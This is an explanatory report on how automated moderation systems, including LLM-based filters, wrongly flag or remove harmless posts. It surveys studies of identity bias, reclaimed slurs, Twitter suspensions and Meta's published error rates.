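The swaps did not explain every high error rate. Google's service often flagged harmless text about Muslims, yet swapping in words for Muslims barely raised its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors. A swap test covers only the words researchers think to swap, so a small effect does not prove that the software treats a group fairly.

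Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested Perspective and filters that companies use to screen AI output. They divided the false positive rate for text about each group by the rate for all text. If a filter wrongly flags 20% of all harmless text and 40% of the harmless text about women, the ratio for women is 2.

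Researchers ran about 568,000 texts through five systems. Most were online comments and social media posts, and the rest were mainly plot summaries of films and television episodes. The systems were Perspective, the Google and OpenAI moderation services, Llama Guard (a language model that Meta adapted for moderation), and Anthropic's Claude with the company's suggested moderation instructions.

Followers of non-Christian religions were the only group whose harmless text fared worse in all five systems. For the three systems that gave yes-or-no answers, Proebsting and colleagues estimated the effect of mentioning each group, holding constant the other groups mentioned and the length of the text. Their estimates imply that mentioning a non-Christian religion multiplied the odds of a wrong flag by about 3.1 for OpenAI's service, 3.8 for Claude and 5.4 for Llama Guard. The figures for Christianity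 were 1.3, 0.9 and 0.8. The study put all non-Christian religions in one category, so it cannot show whether Muslims, Jews or Hindus fared worst.

Some tools also made more errors than usual on text about white people and men, not only minorities. Llama Guard and Claude wrongly flagged comments about white people at about twice their overall rates. Claude also flagged about 25% of the harmless AI-related texts about men, three times its overall rate for such texts. Most of those texts were plot summaries, and violence was the most common theme among the wrongly flagged ones. Perspective had the smallest gaps, with a worst ratio of 1.58 for comments about LGBT people. Proebsting and colleagues see this as evidence that Jigsaw's years of work on the problem had helped.

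The type of error also varied by group. The filters tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. A platform that checked only its hate speech filter would therefore miss many of the errors that affect disabled or gay users.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined filters that remove harmful text from AI training data, and guardrails that screen what people and AI systems write to each other. Both flagged too many mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. Human reviewers would have kept 88.5% of what the training filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. These figures describe precision, not the false positive rate, which is the share of all acceptable content that gets flagged.

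### Political argument, teaching and reclaimed words

Much of the harmless text that filters flag is political. For each system, Proebsting and colleagues read 50 online comments that it had wrongly flagged or scored highly. Politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's 50, 35 of Claude's, 26 of Llama Guard's and 25 of Google's, but only 6 of Perspective's. Perspective's mistakes more often involved coarse language that insulted nobody.

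These results do not establish that OpenAI's filter flagged comments for being political. The researchers counted any mention of a political figure, system or ideology, and did not report how common such mentions were among the comments the filter correctly left alone. They also found that 23 of the same 50 comments expressed bias against an identity group. The original labellers had cleared those comments, but another reader might reasonably call some of them hateful.

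Hartmann and colleagues studied why commercial moderation services made mistakes. They hid words one at a time and in combination to estimate how much each contributed to a score, then two researchers classified 928 supposedly harmless texts that the services had flagged. Neutral sentences in which only a group's name had raised the score made up 27% of the classifications for Microsoft's service, 20% for Amazon's and 6% for Perspective. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% for every service. The researchers also judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed mistakes, and 10% of OpenAI's, were hateful after all.

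*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* tested on the live Twitch platform whether AutoMod, software that holds back viewers' chat messages that streamers may not want, followed Twitch's own rules. Between December 2024 and January 2025, one automated account sent messages in private streams opened for the study, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod caught.

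Researchers first sent AutoMod more than 107,000 comments from four existing collections, with its discrimination filters at their strictest setting. It flagged only 22% of the hateful messages, along with 16% of the harmless ones. The share of harmless messages flagged ranged from 2% for ToxiGen to 41% for DynaHate, a collection of messages written specifically to fool hate speech classifiers. About 73% of the wrongly flagged DynaHate messages contained swearing.

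In a further experiment, the researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all 110, which showed how heavily it relied on particular words. It also did not take the conversation into account. When the researchers sent 100 hateful messages alone and then mixed them with 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35 hateful messages both times.

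Twitch's rules allow people to use sensitive words as terms of endearment or empowerment when that intent is clear. To test whether AutoMod makes this exception, the researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases and had OpenAI's GPT-4o put them into educational, supportive or neutral sentences. One sentence said that all LGBTQ people should live freely, and another called for education about the dangers of ISIS. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these harmless sentences at the "some filtering" setting and 98.5% at the maximum setting.

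These rates are very high, but the researchers designed the test sentences to contain sensitive phrases. Twenty phrases cannot represent everything that teachers, activists or gay viewers write, and people may write less predictably than GPT-4o. Still, AutoMod stopped nearly all of the sentences even though Twitch's written policy allowed them, so the fault lay in the software.

The audit compares how much hate against each group AutoMod missed, but not how many of each group's harmless messages it blocked. One result suggests that blocking affects groups unequally. Some messages never reached AutoMod, apparently because Twitch had already blocked them with a word list, and these messages often contained the n-word. If the list blocks that word regardless of who writes it, it will also block messages from Black viewers who use it among themselves.

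The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who uses it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Black, female and LGBTQ+ annotators said whether they would report posts containing slurs, first imagining that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then that the author was an outsider. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores matched the annotators' answers about outsiders more closely. A platform that relied on those scores would in effect judge posts by Black and gay authors as if outsiders had written them.

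### Whether newer language models reduce the error

Language models can process whole sentences and follow written instructions, so they might avoid mistakes that come from reacting to a single word. Some results support this. OpenAI's service had the smallest overall bias in Hartmann and colleagues' swap tests. In Proebsting and colleagues' template test, it wrongly flagged almost no text about race, gender, religion or disability.

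The improvement did not extend to every group. In the same template test, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged sentences about LGBT people at 3.6 times its overall rate, and sentences about straight people at 1.8 times. OpenAI had trained the service on similar templates, so the good results for the other groups may partly reflect that training. On real comments, where the words around a group's name also matter, the service wrongly flagged comments about non-Christian religions at about twice its overall rate.

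Replacing one system with another can also change which groups a filter treats most strictly. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups through seven systems. They combined each group with the same set of hateful phrases and, in some sentences, a call for exclusion or violence. The systems were Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

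On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The gap between services was larger for some political groups. Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored 0.943 with Mistral's service and 0.417 with OpenAI's. The same kinds of sentences about Christians scored 0.814 with OpenAI's service. One explanation is that hate speech rules usually protect religion but not political opinion.

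The scores are hard to compare across companies because one company's customers may remove a post that scores 0.6 while another's leave it up. A lower average therefore does not prove that a system is more lenient in practice. Most of the sentences were also hateful, so the experiment is better evidence about uneven protection than about over-removal.

The remaining sentences were neutral or positive, and some used a slur in a compliment, such as calling a group's members great people. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service still treated the slur as harmful, while the other systems gave more weight to the positive meaning. It's hard to tell which response is right without knowing who wrote the compliment.

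*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether software can tell reclaimed uses of slurs from derogatory ones, using the 300 posts from *IYKYK*. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. Chance and Chang ran the posts through four general language models and four systems built for moderation, with Perspective as an older point of comparison.

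Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the community's majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Scores were highest for a slur for women and lowest for the n-word, for which nearly every score was below zero. One moderation model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Perspective was among the weaker systems, so the newer ones had improved somewhat, but purpose-built moderation models were not consistently better than general ones.

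Chance and Chang argue that the gap between slurs puts a greater burden on Black users, though they acknowledge that their results cannot establish what causes the gap. Disagreement among the annotators could explain part of it. In *IYKYK*, agreement between annotators was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay men and 0.06 for the n-word, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The software also did best on the slur against women and worst on the n-word. When a majority label is decided by one vote, even a very good model will often be marked wrong. WildGuard's result has a different explanation. Its developers built it to screen conversations with chatbots, not social media posts.

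A platform can give a language model more detailed instructions, which it cannot do with a fixed classifier. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model improved, but Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. Even then, only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were right more often than if every post had been labeled reclaimed. In their explanations, some models simply repeated words from the definitions, including when they reached the wrong answer.

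Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language did not break the rules. Its score for reclaimed posts, on a measure that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model became more lenient overall. Its estimated probability of a violation fell on average by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it was also more likely to miss real abuse.

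Telling a model who wrote a post might help it judge the post, but can also introduce bias. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested five language models on reclaimed slurs, using labels from gender-queer annotators and adding information about the speaker's identity. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added either a stated ethnicity or features of a dialect to English text and asked four language models whether the text was hateful. Some of their answers changed, and how often depended on the ethnicity. Before using such information, a platform would need to know whether it corrected mistakes or caused new ones.

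All the language models that Fasching and Lelkes or Chance and Chang tested date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and may understand context better, but these experiments cannot show whether the problem persists in them, or whether the cheaper models that a platform might use on billions of posts have improved as much.

### The shortage of tests in other languages

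Most of this evidence concerns English. The Twitch researchers name the lack of other languages as a limitation, as do Hartmann and colleagues, who note that the few studies of languages such as Arabic and Hindi often find worse performance than in English. Fasching and Lelkes cite a 2024 study by Das and colleagues in which ChatGPT detected hate speech poorly in English and even less well in other languages.

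Software that performs poorly in a language does not necessarily over-remove posts in it. A classifier with little training in Urdu could miss most Urdu hate speech and still rarely flag a harmless post. Researchers have recently built hate speech collections for Hindi, Nepali, Sinhala, Tamil and Hausa, but a collection designed to test whether software catches abuse may contain few of the prayers, slogans and jokes about politicians needed to test for wrongful removal.

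Translating an English test would not be enough. Swapping a masculine noun for a feminine one in an Arabic sentence can also change the verb and adjective, so the two versions differ by more than one word. A literal translation would also leave out religious phrases and political terms that have no common English equivalent. Native speakers would have to write matched sentences in each dialect, for example the same expression of grief for a relative and for someone killed in a war. Without such tests, researchers cannot tell from the English results how often software mistakes Arabic prayer or Urdu political speech for abuse. The evidence of weaknesses in Meta's Arabic classifiers comes from inside the company rather than from controlled tests.

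### From a flag to a removal

A false positive in a controlled test does not necessarily mean that a website would remove the post, because with most commercial services the website chooses the threshold for removal. Suppose a harmless sentence scores 0.55 and the word "gay" adds 0.24, the average in Hartmann and colleagues' swap tests, for a total of 0.79. A website that removes everything above 0.7 would delete the sentence, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would leave it up.

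The choice of threshold may account for some of the commercial services' errors. On ToxiGen, Perspective classified only 61.6% of sentences correctly, but it scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one 82.9% of the time. Its scores therefore separated the two kinds better than its yes-or-no decisions suggest. A lower threshold would have caught more hate but also produced more false positives. Jigsaw publishes advice on what different scores mean, but Hartmann and colleagues found that most other providers gave customers little help in choosing a threshold.

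A person may also check a flagged post before the platform acts on it. Jigsaw discourages websites from removing comments automatically. On Twitch, AutoMod puts flagged messages in a queue, where the streamer or a moderator can approve them. Review does not undo all the harm, since an approved reply may appear after the conversation has moved on. Reviewers may also trust the software too much and confirm its mistakes. The messages that Twitch blocked before they reached AutoMod never entered the queue.

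Laboratory collections also contain a very different mix of posts from a real platform. Half of the texts in Hartmann and colleagues' tests were hateful, a far higher share than on Twitter on an ordinary day. The harmless texts differ as well. Perspective's false positive rate was 3.3% on Civil Comments and 42.3% on HateXplain. If 1% of a community's harmless posts resembled those in HateXplain and the rest resembled those in Civil Comments, Perspective would wrongly flag 3.7% of them. If 10% did, it would wrongly flag 7.2%. People who swear more, or who often quote abuse to answer it, could therefore face about twice as many wrongful flags, even if the software treats identical posts the same way.

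Outsiders usually don't know which software a platform uses, let alone its thresholds. Fasching thinks it "highly likely" that Facebook, Instagram and X use or are seriously considering systems like the ones in the study, but the companies have not said whether they do. Two platforms could also use the same model and remove different posts, because the surrounding system matters too. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) studied ideological bias in hate speech detection and concluded that the way companies deploy censorship explains differences between language models better than safety training alone.

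## Outside studies of posts removed from live platforms

Outsiders have to monitor a platform to learn which posts it takes down, because controlled tests only measure how software scores a post. Researchers usually record a set of posts soon after publication, then check weeks or months later which ones are gone.

### Telling removal from deletion

The main weakness of this design is that a post can disappear for several reasons. The platform may have removed it or suspended its author, but the author may also have deleted it, closed the account or made it private. On a Facebook page or a YouTube channel, the owner can delete other people's comments too.

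People delete many of their own posts, which can hide a large difference in how a platform treats two communities. Suppose users in communities A and B each delete 10% of their innocent posts, and the platform wrongly removes 0.3% of A's remaining posts and 0.1% of B's. When the researchers return, 10.27% of A's innocent posts are missing and 10.09% of B's. The platform wrongly removed A's posts at three times the rate of B's, yet the totals differ by only 0.18 percentage points. If B's users had deleted 10.5% of their posts instead of 10%, B would appear to be treated worse.

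Suspensions are easier to interpret, because only the platform can suspend an account. But a suspension hides everything the account has posted, so a harmless post may vanish because of something else its author wrote. Researchers also miss any post the platform blocks before they first collect data, and they can't easily tell when the platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people.

This kind of study has become harder on X, formerly Twitter. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) describes how the company ended its data programme for academics soon after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Plans that include large samples of posts now start at $42,000 a month. The European Commission has fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access that EU law requires. The largest study of this kind therefore uses tweets from before the sale.

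### Hateful and harmless tweets after five months

Tonneau and colleagues used a record of every public tweet posted during 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million including retweets. Software had collected each one roughly ten minutes after it appeared. Native speakers labelled 540,000 of these tweets, sampled from eight languages and from four countries where most tweets were in English. They labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's own hate speech policy at the time. "Offensive" meant abusive or profane language that attacked no protected group, which the policy did not prohibit.

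In February 2023, five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still available. The random samples in the eight languages contained 240,000 tweets, of which 706 were hateful. Of those 706, 144 (20.4%) had been removed, not counting tweets whose users had closed their accounts or made them private. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the 706. Another 11.8% had disappeared individually, and Twitter's data do not show whether the company or the user deleted them. Twitter therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets.

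Hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than other tweets. Among tweets in the same language with similar features, hateful ones were 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 5.6). This implies that roughly 18% of comparable non-hateful tweets had also disappeared. The gap fell to 0.2 points when the researchers also adjusted for users' characteristics and treated scams and adult material as separate categories. Scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than other tweets, and adult material 17 points, so Twitter could enforce some of its rules.

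The study's main finding is under-removal. About four in five hateful tweets stayed up, including 48 of the 60 that called for violence. Hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear when all three annotators recognised them as hateful (20.4%) than when only one did (21.3%).

The 18% of non-hateful tweets that were missing amounts to more than 40,000 tweets in this sample, compared with 144 missing hateful ones. Many authors had deleted their own tweets, and a tweet that isn't hateful can still break a rule against spam or pornography, so these counts don't show that nearly everything Twitter removed was within its rules.

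Some of the neutral tweets that went missing came from spammers, so a single harmless tweet can give a misleading picture of an account. The researchers took 4,602 users whose sampled tweet was neutral and examined their other tweets from that day. Twitter had suspended 381 of these users. An automated filter flagged an average of 23% of the suspended users' other tweets as likely scams, compared with 0.2% for users who kept their accounts. The median suspended account was 112 days old, and the median surviving account was 1,035 days old.

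The researchers also wanted to know whether Twitter had removed much hate speech in the ten minutes before collection. They searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that called for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people, and found 90 matches. Only five actually expressed violent hate. A filter that deleted every match would have been wrong 94% of the time, even though the researchers chose the least ambiguous phrases they could.

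### Suspensions by language

The overall figures don't show the large differences between languages. The table compares users who posted a hateful tweet in the sample with all other sampled users.

| Language | Hateful tweets gone | Users with a hateful tweet whom Twitter suspended | Other users whom Twitter suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 22.4% | 12.0% | 27.3% |
| English | 25.9% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
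| French | 19.9% | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| German | 16.2% | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Indonesian | 24.3% | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Portuguese | 9.4% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Spanish | 17.5% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Turkish | 23.2% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| All eight | 20.4% | 8.4% | 8.2% |

Among users with no hateful tweet in the sample, Twitter suspended Arabic speakers 2.6 times as often as English speakers and almost 13 times as often as Spanish speakers. Arabic speakers made up 7,080 of the 17,579 suspended users in this group. Among speakers of the other seven languages, Twitter suspended 8.0% of users with a hateful tweet and 5.6% of those without one. The Arabic figures therefore partly explain why the two rates are nearly equal across all eight languages.

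Annotators checked 10,000 of the Arabic tweets for scams and adult material and found only about 200 examples, far too few to account directly for the 27% suspension rate. Spam could still be part of the reason Twitter suspended so many Arabic accounts, since they were small, with a median of 72 followers against 241 for English. Adult material was more common in Turkish, where annotators found it in more than 5% of tweets, and 72% of those tweets disappeared. After Tonneau and colleagues adjusted for account age, followers, activity, and the scam and adult-material labels, Arabic tweets were still 12 percentage points more likely to disappear than English ones.

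This is a reason to investigate Twitter's treatment of Arabic speakers, but it does not establish that the company wrongly suspended them. Automated accounts also post harmless tweets, which labels for scams and pornography would not cover. Settling the question would require Arabic speakers to read what the suspended accounts had posted, and Twitter to disclose which rule it applied to each account.

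The figures for hateful tweets are much less certain, because each language had only 32 to 181 of them. In the Arabic sample, Twitter suspended nine of the 75 users with a hateful tweet. The samples were too small to show reliably whether hate raised the chance of removal more in one language than in another, unless the difference was at least about 18 percentage points. No single language stood out after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

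### Why classifiers flagged harmless tweets

The researchers also used the labelled tweets to test whether Twitter could have removed hate speech automatically. They ran the tweets through Perspective, widely used open-source classifiers and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. No system had both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no answers, and where it caught much of the hate speech, its precision was very low.

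Part of the difficulty is that only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Even if a classifier ranked every hateful tweet above every other tweet, a platform that removed the 0.5% with the highest scores would be correct in at most 58% of its removals. With the real classifiers, the top 3.2% of scores included only about half of the hateful tweets on average, so if a platform removed everything in that range, fewer than one removal in twenty would be correct.

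Perspective was the best of the scoring systems in all eight languages, but its performance varied greatly between them. The researchers measured performance by average precision, which summarises precision as the threshold falls and the system catches more of the hate. A perfect system scores 1. Perspective scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish.

Most of the harmless tweets with high scores were offensive without attacking a protected group, quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, or would have been hateful only in a particular context or with a small change of spelling. The first kind made up 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of scores, and often outnumbered the hateful ones there. Swearing and counter-speech also caused many of the errors in the controlled tests.

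GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged too many posts as hateful, even though it was instructed not to flag posts that were merely offensive, political or profane. Some of these errors may come from the wording of the instructions, which defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. That seems broader than the annotators' definition, which covered inciting violence or directly attacking a group. The model also judged each tweet without the surrounding conversation.

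The classifiers were more useful for choosing which tweets people should review. In a simulation, moderators read the tweets that ranked highest for likely hate and early engagement. Preventing 80% of users' engagement with hateful tweets in the eight languages would have cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue with three reviewers per tweet, and as little as 1.3% with one fast reviewer. With the staff Twitter reported in 2023, moderators would have prevented almost none of this engagement in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. The simulation assumes that moderators recognise hate correctly, so it cannot estimate how many harmless posts they would remove by mistake.

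### Suspensions of Trump and Biden supporters

American conservatives have long complained that platforms target them, and Twitter did suspend them more often. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, summarises a study he and four co-authors published in Nature. They examined 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the US election in October 2020, half using the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

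But the two groups had also behaved differently before the election. The researchers rated 60 news sites for trustworthiness and counted how often each user linked to the low-rated ones. The median user in the Trump group shared four times as many of these links as the median user in the Biden group. A platform that punished such links without regard to politics would therefore have suspended more Trump supporters.

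A hypothetical example shows how large a gap in suspension rates a politically neutral rule can produce. Suppose a platform suspends 30% of users who often share false stories and 2% of everyone else, regardless of their politics. If 60% of one political camp and 10% of the other often share such stories, the platform suspends 18.8% of the first camp and 4.8% of the second. Those rates are close to the real ones.

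Eight professional fact-checkers had rated the sites, and many conservatives regard fact-checkers as left-leaning, so "low-quality" may just mean conservative. The researchers therefore also collected ratings from 970 members of the public, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* notes that this panel gave relatively high ratings to the New York Post and the Daily Mail, two right-leaning papers. Trump supporters still shared more links to low-quality sites, even when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings.

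Ratings of whole sites are still a crude measure, because an unreliable site can publish a true story and most posts contain no link. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) tried to avoid both problems by using data from Community Notes, a system on X in which users propose corrections to individual posts. X displays a correction only if users who normally disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

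In a sample of notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% concerned posts by Republicans. Among notes that users rated helpful, 70% did, or 2.3 Republican posts for every Democratic one. The gap widened despite the requirement for agreement across camps, which suggests that it wasn't just the result of Democrats proposing more notes against their opponents. Posting volume doesn't explain the gap either, since a random sample of tweets contained more by Democrats. Popular posts may attract more notes, but Republican posts were still more likely to get a helpful note after the researchers adjusted for follower numbers and topic.

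These studies make differences in users' behaviour a credible explanation for the gap in suspensions, but nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended each account. The Nature study covered nine months that included the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, after which Twitter suspended Donald Trump, so some of his supporters may have lost accounts over posts about violence rather than unreliable news. Iyer (2024), in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, quotes the paper's conclusion that political orientation was "not a unique predictor of getting suspended". Twitter could have suspended many Trump supporters for good reason and still have treated others unfairly.

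The study also does not estimate how many suspensions in either group were wrongful, and its authors acknowledge that their results do not rule out bias. To test for bias directly, researchers would need to know which rule Twitter applied to each account and have people from both camps judge whether the user had broken it. The same caution applies to suspension figures for other groups. *Analyzing COVID-19 disinformation on Twitter using the hashtags #scamdemic and #plandemic* (2022) found that during 2020 Twitter suspended more than a fifth of the users of those two hashtags, which promoted the idea that the pandemic was a fraud or a plot. Black users' accounts made up a disproportionate share of the suspensions.

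### Deleted comments in France, Germany and Sweden

Some researchers judge missing posts against the law instead of the platform's rules. For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, collected comments from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, and checked whether those that later disappeared were legal under national law. Depending on the country and platform, between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal.

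Governments have threatened to fine platforms for leaving illegal posts up, and critics fear that companies respond by deleting lawful posts as well. Evidence that nearly all deleted comments are legal is useful in the debate over such legislation.

The platforms' own rules forbid spam, many insults and other lawful speech, so it doesn't follow that they made mistakes in up to 99.7% of cases. The people who ran the pages, or the commenters themselves, may also have deleted some of the comments.

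The percentage also lacks a baseline. If 99% of all comments are legal, about 99% of randomly deleted comments would be legal too. To show that platforms target lawful opinion, researchers would have to compare deleted comments with similar ones that stayed up.

### Posts about an Australian referendum

Reset Tech Australia's *Is political content over- or under-moderated?* examined how TikTok, Facebook and X handled posts for and against the Voice, a proposed body to advise parliament on matters affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Australians voted on the proposal in October 2023. The group counted a post as over-moderated if a platform had wrongly removed it, labelled it or shown it to fewer people.

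The estimated rate of over-moderation ranged from 0.25% on Facebook to 2% on X. The group expected its method to overestimate these rates, so the true ones were probably lower. It found some sign that X over-moderated posts with the hashtag #VoteNo, but no significant bias overall. By contrast, the platforms failed to act on 75% to 100% of the misleading posts about the voting process, even after learning of them.

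Low rates in one campaign are weak evidence about other political speech. The referendum was a domestic debate, mostly in English, with few of the foreign words or banned organisations that cause errors elsewhere. At rates this low, a handful of posts can also make one side appear worse treated. Platforms can also tilt a debate through what they promote. The study found that Facebook's video recommendations favoured #VoteNo content by a factor of five, a much larger imbalance than it found in removals.

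### Topics that disappear with the insults

Platforms may also change a debate even when every removal follows the rules. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) simulated how American political discussion would change if Twitter removed all toxic tweets. They drew 5 million political tweets from a representative sample of US users, whom earlier researchers had found by generating random account numbers. They then deleted the tweets that Perspective scored as highly toxic and measured how the remaining discussion differed from the original.

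For this they used embeddings, which turn each tweet into a long list of numbers so that tweets with similar meanings lie close together. The tweets form a cloud of points, and the researchers compared the cloud before and after the removals with a measure called the Bhattacharyya distance. For clouds with a normal distribution, the formula is

Distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)]

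Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the two clouds, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe their spread, and Σ is the average of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The first part of the formula grows when the average meaning shifts, and the second grows when the spread changes, for example because tweets on unusual subjects were removed. Removing tweets at random would not change the centre or the spread much.

Removing toxic tweets moved the centre and narrowed the spread. At a toxicity threshold of 0.8, the change was about as large as if the researchers had deleted four of the 67 topics in the data at random, and about a fifth of the largest change possible from removing the same number of tweets. The removal thinned out the subjects that people discuss angrily rather than eliminating four whole topics.

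Habibi and colleagues tested whether the measure reflected only the loss of swear words. They mathematically removed the part of each embedding that reflected toxicity, so that a rude tweet and a polite one with the same message would have the same position. Removing tweets still distorted the discussion, which means that subject matter had disappeared along with the insults.

If people discuss some subjects more angrily than others, even a toxicity filter that makes no mistakes will remove more posts about those subjects. A rule against toxic language therefore restricts people who are angry about a policy more than people who are content with it.

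The simulation used tweets that Twitter's own moderation had left up, so it is not evidence of what Twitter removed. It also deleted every rude political post, which few platforms would do. Some of the deleted tweets would have been hateful, so the loss of four topics' worth of discussion does not measure over-removal.

As an alternative to deletion, the researchers had a language model rewrite toxic tweets without the abuse. One tweet swore at "60+ million so-called Americans" for how they had voted, and the model changed the insult to "I strongly disagree with you." Rewriting reduced toxicity while distorting the discussion less than deletion did. But it would also attribute to users words they did not write, and a platform that did this without asking them would still be interfering with their speech.

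## Company error figures and appeal outcomes

A platform knows which posts it removed and under which rule, so it can check a sample of its own removals for mistakes. Meta began publishing estimates from such checks in 2025. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company estimated that one to two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. Meta was removing millions of posts a day, so even the lower estimate implies hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals daily.

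### The changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, mainly about immigration and gender. According to Social Media Today's summary, Mark Zuckerberg explained the changes by saying Meta had been censoring too much.

Meta also decided to rely more on users' reports to find lesser violations, while its software would keep searching for illegal posts and severe violations. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes until it could improve them, and raised the thresholds for others. In some cases it began to require more than one review before a removal.

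Meta said that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States compared with the last quarter of 2024. In August, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. These figures count mistakes, not the share of removals that were correct, so part of the improvement probably came from Meta removing fewer posts in a range of policy areas in early 2025.

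Relaxing an overbroad rule helps users whose harmless posts would otherwise be removed, just as enforcing the rules more accurately does. Meta's error figures don't capture that benefit, because the company checks removals only against its own policies.

Meta defines prevalence as the share of all views that go to posts that break a rule. After the changes, the prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in early 2025, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. It reached 0.20–0.21% by mid-2026, but Meta had changed its reviewer training in the meantime and attributed the latest increase to world events.

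### One removal in ten, one post in thousands

Meta published its first worldwide error figures in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The company also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted.

The two statements describe the same data with different denominators. Out of every 100,000 posts, Meta removed fewer than 1,000, or less than 1%. About a tenth of those removals were mistakes, so Meta wrongly removed fewer than 100 posts, or less than 0.1% of the total.

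Meta probably wrongly removed well below 0.1% of posts that quarter. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports Meta's counts of more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. With 90% of removals correct on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, those counts imply about 365 million and 125 million total removals. Meta said that people had posted "hundreds of billions" of items. If the total was 200 billion, Meta removed about one post in 400 and wrongly removed about one in 3,800.

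At that rate, a person who posted ten times a day would have a post removed by mistake about once a year, if everyone's posts were equally likely to be removed by mistake. The total is still about 570,000 wrongful removals a day.

Mistakes in the United States reportedly fell by 75%, but the worldwide figures show no comparable gain in the accuracy of removals. Meta's estimated error rate for December 2024 was one to two in ten, which means a precision of 80% to 90%. Precision in late 2025 was barely above that range on Facebook and within it on Instagram. The comparison is rough because the December estimate excluded large spam attacks, and Meta does not mention such an exclusion in its description of the newer measure.

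For the fourth quarter of 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) described the rate of mistakes as consistent, with one exception. False positives more than doubled "during a very brief period of the quarter due to a bug". Meta did not say there what the bug did, how long it lasted or whose posts it removed. If the daily number doubled for three days, Meta would have wrongly removed about 1.7 million extra posts, raising the quarter's total by only 3%. The quarterly figure would barely change even if all those posts came from one country in the week of an election.

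Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has the latest figures, for the end of June 2026. It puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Instagram seems to have improved, with mistakes falling from about 13% to 8% of removals. Facebook's figure has hardly changed.

### How Meta checks its removals

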